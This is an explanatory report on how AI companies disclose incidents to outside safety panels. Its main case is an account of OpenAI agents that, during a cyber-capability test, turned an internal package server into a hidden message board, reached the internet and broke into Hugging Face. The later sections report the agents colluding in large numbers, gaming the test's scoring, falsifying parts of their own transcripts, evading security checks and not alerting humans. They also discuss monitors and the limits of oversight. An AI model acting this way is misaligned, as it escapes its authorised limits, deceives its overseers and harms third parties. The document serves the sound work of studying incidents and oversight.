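# Disclosing AI incidents to outside safety advisory panels

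## What outside safety panels are and what they need to know

An outside safety panel advises on, reviews or oversees an AI company's safety, but its members do not manage the company. It may be a committee of the company's board of directors, a council of experts that the company assembled, a team that investigates a single event, or a scientific panel that governments set up.

Outside safety panels depend on the company for nearly everything they know about an incident. When an AI system causes harm or does something that nobody authorised, the company holds the logs, and its staff decide whether the event counts as an incident and write the first account of it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared laws, standards and company practice and found that the main responsibility for monitoring usually falls on the organisations that develop,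 provide or deploy the system. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which came out of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, says that unless companies keep records that outsiders can audit, oversight "remains dependent on what companies choose to disclose".

### Four kinds of body

The best-known board committee of this sort is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) kept a nonprofit in control of the new commercial company. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Within a year, its chair must be someone who does not also sit on the commercial company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in a KPBS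 report (2025) that the committee would have the right to control safety procedures and halt a model's release.

A company expert council has far less to work with. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers selected by the company to advise it on how its products affect users' mental health. OpenAI promised them regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement contains no promise of incident reports, internal documents or freedom to publish.

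A contracted investigator agrees terms with the company beforehand. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took this role after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026. Such work can be unpaid, and METR took no fee. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) makes clear that OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information from the published text. This is fairly typical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

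Public scientific panels get their standing from governments. The European Union's panel can send the European Commission a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model, when it suspects a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission may then request access to the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, stresses that the panel itself cannot compel access or require anyone to act on its findings.

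Terms vary from one body to the next, so the table gives the usual case.

| Kind of body | Who appoints it | Whom it answers to | What it may demand | Whether it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | The board of directors | The full board | Reports and information from management; at OpenAI, also a halt to a release | Normally only through the company |
| Company expert council | Management | Management | Nothing by right; members can ask | Normally only with the company's agreement |
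| Contracted investigator | The company, by agreement | Its own organisation, within the agreed terms | Whatever the agreement lists | Yes, after redactions |
| Public scientific panel | A government or international body | That government or body | In the EU, nothing directly; an alert may lead the Commission to request access | As its founding rules allow |

Only the expert council and the scientific panel are strictly advisory. A board committee can make decisions, and an investigator establishes facts. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions, doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows because Meta created it but must follow its rulings on individual posts. All of these bodies need to be told about incidents, since even a committee with the power to stop a release cannot use that power on an incident it has not heard about.

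### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authority. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a working safeguard. An event can be both, as when an agent exceeds its authority by breaking out of its test environment but damages nothing. Many official definitions of an incident would exclude such an event.

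The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which intends its definition as a global benchmark, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm "hazards". The EU's AI Act uses a narrower category, the "serious incident", with a similar list of harms but stricter criteria for most of them. Disruption of infrastructure, for example, must be both serious and irreversible. Two public collections of cases use broader definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", and the AIAAIC Repository includes events that potentially cause harm.

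California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require harm that has already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition; an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53.

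A definition of "incident" needs to be wide enough to include early warnings but narrow enough to avoid overwhelming readers with trivial reports. The Future Society recommends a compromise in which companies must report severe incidents and may report near misses voluntarily. The voluntary part is the weak one for an outside panel, because near misses are the events a company can most easily keep to itself. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

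People also disagree about whether incidents include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, or slow social effects such as job losses, neither of which looks like a malfunction on a particular day. Nobody has settled when an incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. A company that reports a week of related break-ins as one incident will seem to its panel to have fewer problems than a company that reports them as nine.

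### Three delays

Three delays can occur before an outside body learns of an incident. The detection delay runs from the event until someone at the company recognises it as an incident. The documentation delay runs from then until a written internal record exists. The notice delay runs from the creation of that record until the company tells the outside body.

In an invented case, an AI agent assigned to fix software bugs finds a password in a log file on 3 March and uses it to open another firm's database without setting off an alarm. On 17 March an engineer investigating odd network traffic works out what happened. The security team files a written report on 24 March, and the company briefs its expert council on 23 April. The detection delay is 14 days, the documentation delay is 7 and the notice delay is 30. The council therefore learns of the break-in 51 days after it happened, although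 the company can truthfully say that it briefed the council within a month of the report.

Automated monitoring removes only part of the delay in detecting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. Faults in a cloud service may not resemble an agent that oversteps its instructions, so the figure is at best a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a company with good monitors will learn of many problems from its users. Monitors also produce so many alerts that separating real incidents from false alarms takes substantial work.

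Written records are thinnest for models used only inside the company. The Future Society notes that dangerous behaviour often appears first in this internal use, which outside documentation rules do not cover. The company also has reasons to delay giving notice of an incident, since disclosure can bring lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and a damaged reputation. A legal duty to report helps only the recipients the law names. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says the designers of a reporting system must decide which events to report, what information to give, who must or may report, and who receives the results. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act set deadlines for reporting to public authorities, so a company can meet them without telling its own expert council.

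### What a complete account contains

A prompt notice may still contain too little for a panel to judge an incident for itself. The panel needs the raw records: what users and staff asked of the system, what the system did, its written reasoning where the company stores it, and any change to its task or permissions. It also needs a chronology that covers both the system's behaviour and the company's response. The account should include earlier related events, because a fourth break-in calls for different advice than a first. It should also cover the decisions people made, such as who approved the deployment and who chose to continue after the first warning. Finally, it should state plainly what the company still does not know. Otherwise, a panel may assume there is no problem wherever the company reports no finding.

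Sidhu and colleagues divide much of this into technical and organisational context. The organisational part includes design changes after release, the safeguards the company had documented, and how staff approve decisions and escalate concerns. It is easy to neglect because no log captures it automatically. The technical part can also be incomplete, because the memory systems of AI agents may not let anyone trace an incident afterwards, and logging what users type raises privacy concerns.

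In July 2026 METR published a list of questions for outside investigators of AI misbehaviour. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also ask whether the agent deceived people or colluded with other copies, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Other questions cover root causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR concedes that answering all of them could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to get the basic facts out sooner. A panel that receives these early findings needs to know how much is still unanswered.

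The company may also have altered the evidence behind a summary. Goyal and colleagues simulated an auditor who must tell whether a developer has reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. The researchers tested this on 1,500 small classifiers they had trained themselves. These are much simpler than a commercial chatbot, so the result is only suggestive for incident investigations.

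### Scope, leaks and whistleblowing

A review's scope is the set of events, systems, dates and questions it covers. A company may have good reasons to limit the scope, such as customers' privacy, trade secrets, an unfixed security hole or a shortage of time. Selective scoping means setting the scope so that relevant matters fall outside it, whether or not anyone intended that. The definition leaves out motive because outsiders can rarely prove it, and because the panel's information is equally incomplete either way. Outsiders can more easily check whether the company has stated the exclusion and given a reason, and whether anyone else is examining what it left out.

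*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a borderline case. In its May 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised an outside compliance review about once a year and limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". To its credit, the company made this limit public. But a reviewer who kept to it could confirm that staff had followed every step in checking a safeguard, even if the safeguard did not work.

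When a company's official account of an incident is incomplete, staff sometimes disclose what is missing. A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information. Whistleblowing is disclosure that the law protects, and that protection usually depends on what the person discloses and to whom. An engineer who sends an incident report to a regulator may be a whistleblower, but sending the same report to a journalist or a friendly panel member may be an unprotected leak. A panel that hopes to hear from staff therefore needs to find out whether the law, or at least the company's own policy, protects staff who disclose information to it.

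The Future Society wants legislators to extend whistleblower protection to reports of AI hazards that have not yet caused harm, and to void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop such reports to the authorities. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on the freedom of staff to speak up. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% each, and Microsoft and xAI got 75% each. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no commitment against retaliation.

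### The December 2025 assessment of company frameworks

Those marks come from a wider assessment, from December 2025, of what companies promise in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not address and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. One researcher scored governance first, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

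The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance, where Anthropic scored highest at 49% and Cohere lowest at 7%. Results on independent oversight were very uneven.

| What the framework should commit to | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI 90%, Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or below |
| An oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75% | Google DeepMind 10%; ten at 0% |
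| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | Cohere 25%; Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%; seven at 0% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Three at 25%; eight at 0% |
| No interference with outside findings | None | All twelve at 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to outside panels. None of the twelve frameworks commits the company to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. OpenAI received a high mark for its board committee because its framework's wording lets the committee require reports and information from management and lets the board reverse a decision.

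These scores rate documents, so they would be low for a company with sound practices but little paperwork and high for one that ignores its own well-written policy. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The paper also discloses that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which has the top mark for external audit. Anthropic was scored before it released a new version of its policy in February 2026.

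Even a high score may have little to do with incidents. Anthropic earned its 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board of directors that receives the company's reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. Those reports accompany deployment decisions, so the trust could receive every one on time and still not hear about an incident a month after release.

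## OpenAI's board safety committee and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee tied for the highest mark on board oversight in that assessment. Its hardest case so far was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. More than six weeks before the attack, some OpenAI staff had seen an agent get onto the internet without permission. None of the company's three main accounts of the attack gives the date when the committee first heard about either incident.

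### The committee's place and powers

OpenAI has had two boards since its restructuring in October 2025. One governs the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and includes the safety committee. The other governs OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's stock, but it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett called it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company this way.

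The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that the board of a public benefit corporation must consider society's interests as well as shareholders', and normally decides how to weigh them. On safety and security, however, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that considers the whole restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, nevertheless called this rule the most important gain in the deal in its *November update*.

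The committee oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, and it can also require smaller measures to reduce a risk. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to the Attorney General but has not published it, nor has it published the September 2024 board resolution that first defined the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval, or whether restarting a cybersecurity test after a break-in is one of them.

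The committee's rights to information are weaker than its powers to act. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever that board regularly receives, along with any other safety information it gets. The company must also lend the Foundation staff and technology free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But none of this obliges management to report an incident. If managers haven't told the company's board about an event, the chair won't learn of it from that board's papers and would have to know enough to ask.

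The California memorandum requires the Foundation to give the state's Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Neither state's published terms require similar notice to the safety committee about incidents.

The committee had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Another member is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024. Kolter has never been on the company's board, and until September 2026 he was the only Foundation director who wasn't. The agreements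 set a one-year deadline for finding a second such director.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

OpenAI reconstructed the attack hour by hour in its technical report of 26 August 2026. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can build working attacks on flawed software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. The agents turned one of the few things they could reach, an internal server that supplied software packages, into a message board and a route to the internet. Agents running on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the later break-in. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

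| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents on the package server | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
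| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found the administrator-level break-in and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | No sign that anyone noticed |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about its own data |
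| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Responders connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

The reconstruction goes back further, to a file that agents wrote to the server on 20 April, but OpenAI does not mention anyone seeing the file at the time.

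On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the server as a message board. When the server failed on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know the message board existed. They fixed the flaw they could see and wiped the message board without realising its significance. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and the agents were back online within a day or so.

The delays defined earlier can be roughly measured here. Agents reached the internet through the server on 26 May, and OpenAI opened the first security incident it describes on 5 July, 40 days later. A team had seen some of this activity in late May, so most of that detection delay came from people not recognising what it meant. The attack on Hugging Face took less time to recognise, about nine days from the first access on 11 July.

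Even then, OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is a fair description of the alert, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before the alert.

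OpenAI has since accepted much of the criticism. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account published the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

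OpenAI also admits that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate itself, already knowing what to look for. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it understands it. One had gone off on 27 June, and staff had investigated it.

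### What the committee heard, and when

OpenAI made three public statements about the committee's part in the response. On 21 July it wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the strict new controls in its research systems and on their impact. A week later it promised to go over the results of its review with the committee and with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders. On 26 August it wrote that the investigation and the repairs had "been subject to review" through its safety governance processes, and that the committee provided independent oversight at board level.

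So the committee knew something by 21 July. The public evidence is consistent with a notice delay of anywhere from a few hours to 16 days, counted from the security incident of 5 July. If someone briefed the committee on 5 or 6 July, its members had a chance to question the restart of the tests. The attack was already over if they were first briefed on 20 or 21 July.

Not For Private Gain (2026) examined these events in a September report by lawyers and policy staff at two nonprofits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode. The coalition says it does not know whether the committee played any role in the events, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures to contain agents. Citing OpenAI's 21 July disclosure, it also writes that OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation. In that disclosure, OpenAI promised only to brief the committee about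 controls and to conduct a review with it after the company had finished its own. Hearing the results in this way is a much narrower role than setting the investigation's questions. The August report comes closer to supporting the coalition's claim, but it still does not describe what the committee saw, asked for or changed.

The coalition infers from the chronology that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, citing the decision of 27 June, the quick restart in July and an employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This seems right, and OpenAI's own admissions support it. The coalition also infers that the company may be breaking its duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and rates it "potentially noncompliant" on that point. The evidence for this suspicion is much weaker, because on-call staff can misjudge an alert without anyone putting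 profit first, and the chronology contains little about why people decided as they did.

It also does not show that management hid the warnings from the committee. For most of May and June, the leaders who might have told the committee about the message board had not heard of it themselves, so better information rights at the top would not have fixed the problem. But by the time of the 5 July break-in, leaders knew that agents had taken administrator control of a research server. If OpenAI had been required to report such an event to the committee immediately, its members would have known six days before the attack on Hugging Face, though they would have had only two days to object before the tests resumed.

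The model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI was never going to release, and the committee is best known for its power to stop releases. The memorandum's wording covers model development, so the committee probably had authority over the tests, but it may not routinely examine research models. In the parts of Kolter's testimony that the coalition quotes, he describes questions that the committee asks before its final review of a model. If the committee looks closely at models mainly during that review, it might never look closely at one that stays inside the company.

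Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had a similar gap in its information, because the company's 2025 policy tied the reports the trust received to deployment decisions. Kolter's formal rights are broader, because a company's board papers cover much more than releases. Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Anthropic's founding documents commit it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Staff cannot tell from so general a purpose when to report an incident. The comparison applies only to the 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

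OpenAI is writing a protocol for AI systems that act outside their instructions. It will set out what staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test or approve a restart. This addresses the failure between 27 June and 5 July fairly directly, but the published outline has no step for telling the committee. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their outside investigation can't fill the gap in the committee's history.

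### Two delayed releases and a shortage of staff

The committee has used its powers at least twice. When O'Brien asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever halted or changed a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. He did answer when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026, by coincidence the day an agent left the first message on the package server. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice, and that its requests for more data before the final review had delayed a model many other times. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

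Kolter's quoted testimony is the best available evidence that the committee is more than a formality. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, rates the company "compliant" on this power. But the testimony does not identify the models or explain the committee's reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether two formal requests is many or few. It also concerns models awaiting release, when management comes to the committee for approval and the committee can withhold it until it gets answers. The committee lacks that leverage after an incident because nobody is waiting for its approval.

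The coalition's main complaint is that the committee lacks capacity. All its members are part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence of staff supporting its oversight. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive by September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, and the coalition accepts that such research is not the nonprofit's job. Even so, the description is odd because the nonprofit is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

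Part-time members are normal on board committees, and OpenAI may have support arrangements that it has not announced. The restructuring agreements also let the committee borrow the company's employees. They could help with technical questions, but they may be reviewing decisions made by managers they will return to. For incidents, the committee needs someone who reads the security team's records every week and knows which entries matter. Even one full-time analyst with that access could have spotted the entry of 5 July.

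The overlap between the two boards is a related worry. In early September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and by the coalition's count six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The newest two, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run Nubank and BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. OpenAI announced their appointments on 21 July, the day it disclosed the attack. The overlap does help information reach the Foundation, because directors on both boards hear whatever the company's board hears. But they may be less willing to act on it if a delay would cost the company money.

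### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is a specialist in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and led OpenAI's research on it from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so the committee now has two members who can follow the company's board meetings without owing the company a director's duty of loyalty. In his government job he will step aside from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

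In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three, though he called these figures subjective. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. He wanted the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that is hard to apply to a committee whose proceedings are confidential.

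His appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, some weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, counted two such directors out of eleven and concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. That is a reasonable complaint about the board as a whole, but one more independent expert makes a much bigger difference on the committee, where only a handful of people do the work. His appointment did not, however, add a duty to report incidents to the committee.

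### The annual report and the lawsuit

The memorandum gives the public one regular source of information, a report the company must publish at least once a year demonstrating progress toward its mission. The first was due in late October 2026. It had not appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it since. The coalition wants the report to explain how OpenAI kept the committee informed as it discovered incidents, and how the committee responded. The memorandum does not require that much detail, and OpenAI could probably satisfy its wording with a report about scientific discoveries and charitable grants.

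OpenAI must also make senior staff available to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office every quarter and provide timely information about its operations. Bonta evidently found this insufficient. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

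California's attorney general is suing the Foundation as well as the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated openly, published a detailed technical report and notified the affected organisations. No court has tested the allegations. If the case goes forward, the state could seek the committee's minutes and briefing papers from July, which would probably establish when its members first heard about the agents.

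## The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

While OpenAI was still investigating what its agents had done to Hugging Face, it let three outside researchers read the agents' records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, worked under contract to METR. They published their report on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's, and described their terms of access in detail. They learned far more than a panel would from briefings alone, but OpenAI controlled which records they saw and had to approve the questions they could answer.

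### Terms of access

METR had just called for investigations of this kind. It published its list of questions for outside investigators on 28 July, and the next day it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely followed the list and covered the agents' models, instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour.

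The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They read raw transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't run new tests on the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

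METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. It also depends on AI companies for future invitations. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders, and that this worry had affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for the admission, but readers can't tell which passages the worry changed.

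OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times before publication. It redacted non-public information and commented on matters such as emphasis and tone. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the research model. METR kept a useful protection by stating at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not acknowledge, and it wrote that OpenAI had not.

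These publication terms were better than those METR got for its other work at OpenAI that summer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organizations gave OpenAI a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed.

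### Three visits and an incomplete record

OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice after they questioned whether their records were complete.

| Visit in 2026 | Records available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then some 200 more transcripts. All 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the records were |
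| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and entries | They could date events and trace messages, but found that they had only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | Nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | They had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |

To check the records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Its staff had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses.

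On 3 August, METR had asked OpenAI for broader data. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take much longer, and METR was willing to continue with what it had as long as it could say what was missing. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search that picked out agents using the message board. This time the investigators matched 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and identified the likely author of six more.

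Nothing in this history suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone, and its own test confirmed the shortfall. But a panel that received the same selection and could not test it would have had no reason to suspect that about 70% was missing. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of the name of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

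### What the agents were doing

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents using the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents that had already been active on the board for some hours took part.

OpenAI had already described the message board at Black Hat, a security conference. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) credits METR and Redwood with new details of how the agents used it. The number of agents also changed how people outside the company understood the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the roughly 700 agents with an earlier belief that one or two were responsible.

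The investigators also corrected the motive reported in July, when The Decoder summarised OpenAI's disclosure as saying that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. The transcripts showed that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the "flag", a piece of data that proves a task is complete, for any task. They withheld these flags because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

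The difference matters because a panel that thought the agents wanted the answers might recommend guarding the answers more closely, even though these agents already had them. The investigators' response to OpenAI's question points to a different problem. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the way the task requires. An agent with an impossible task had a strong incentive to look for a way around it, and the package server let it find other agents in the same position.

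Two other findings depended on the raw transcripts, which the investigators searched for any agent that had tried to alert a human to the cheating or the break-in. None had, though between three and six briefly considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords was not its task.

They also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of what happened. In one test, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed better ones.

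In its shorter account, OpenAI wrote that the models "communicated through unauthorized channels" and listed the systems they reached. An outsider could not have learned from that summary how many agents took part, why they did it, or that some had tampered with the evidence. Hugging Face's logs could not have shown this either, because the message board and the agents' reasoning were on OpenAI's systems.

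### What the investigators could not verify

There were more than a thousand transcripts, and many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which language models process text). Three people could not read them all in six days, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and then tried to check the results by hand.

Using this assistant was risky because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found no sign that its assistants had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. It did find many ordinary mistakes. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.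 When the investigators asked for a second opinion, another assistant partly excused the behaviour because other agents on the message board had approved it.

The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. They had time to absorb little of what three of the searches found about large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. Their counts of agents and messages rest on simpler methods and are probably sound, but their descriptions of what the agents were trying to do deserve more caution.

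Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the investigation was hardly a complete study, citing the short visits and the reliance on AI. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigation was incomplete, and METR never claimed otherwise. But without AI assistance, the investigators would have had to work from a small sample of transcripts, which could have been just as misleading.

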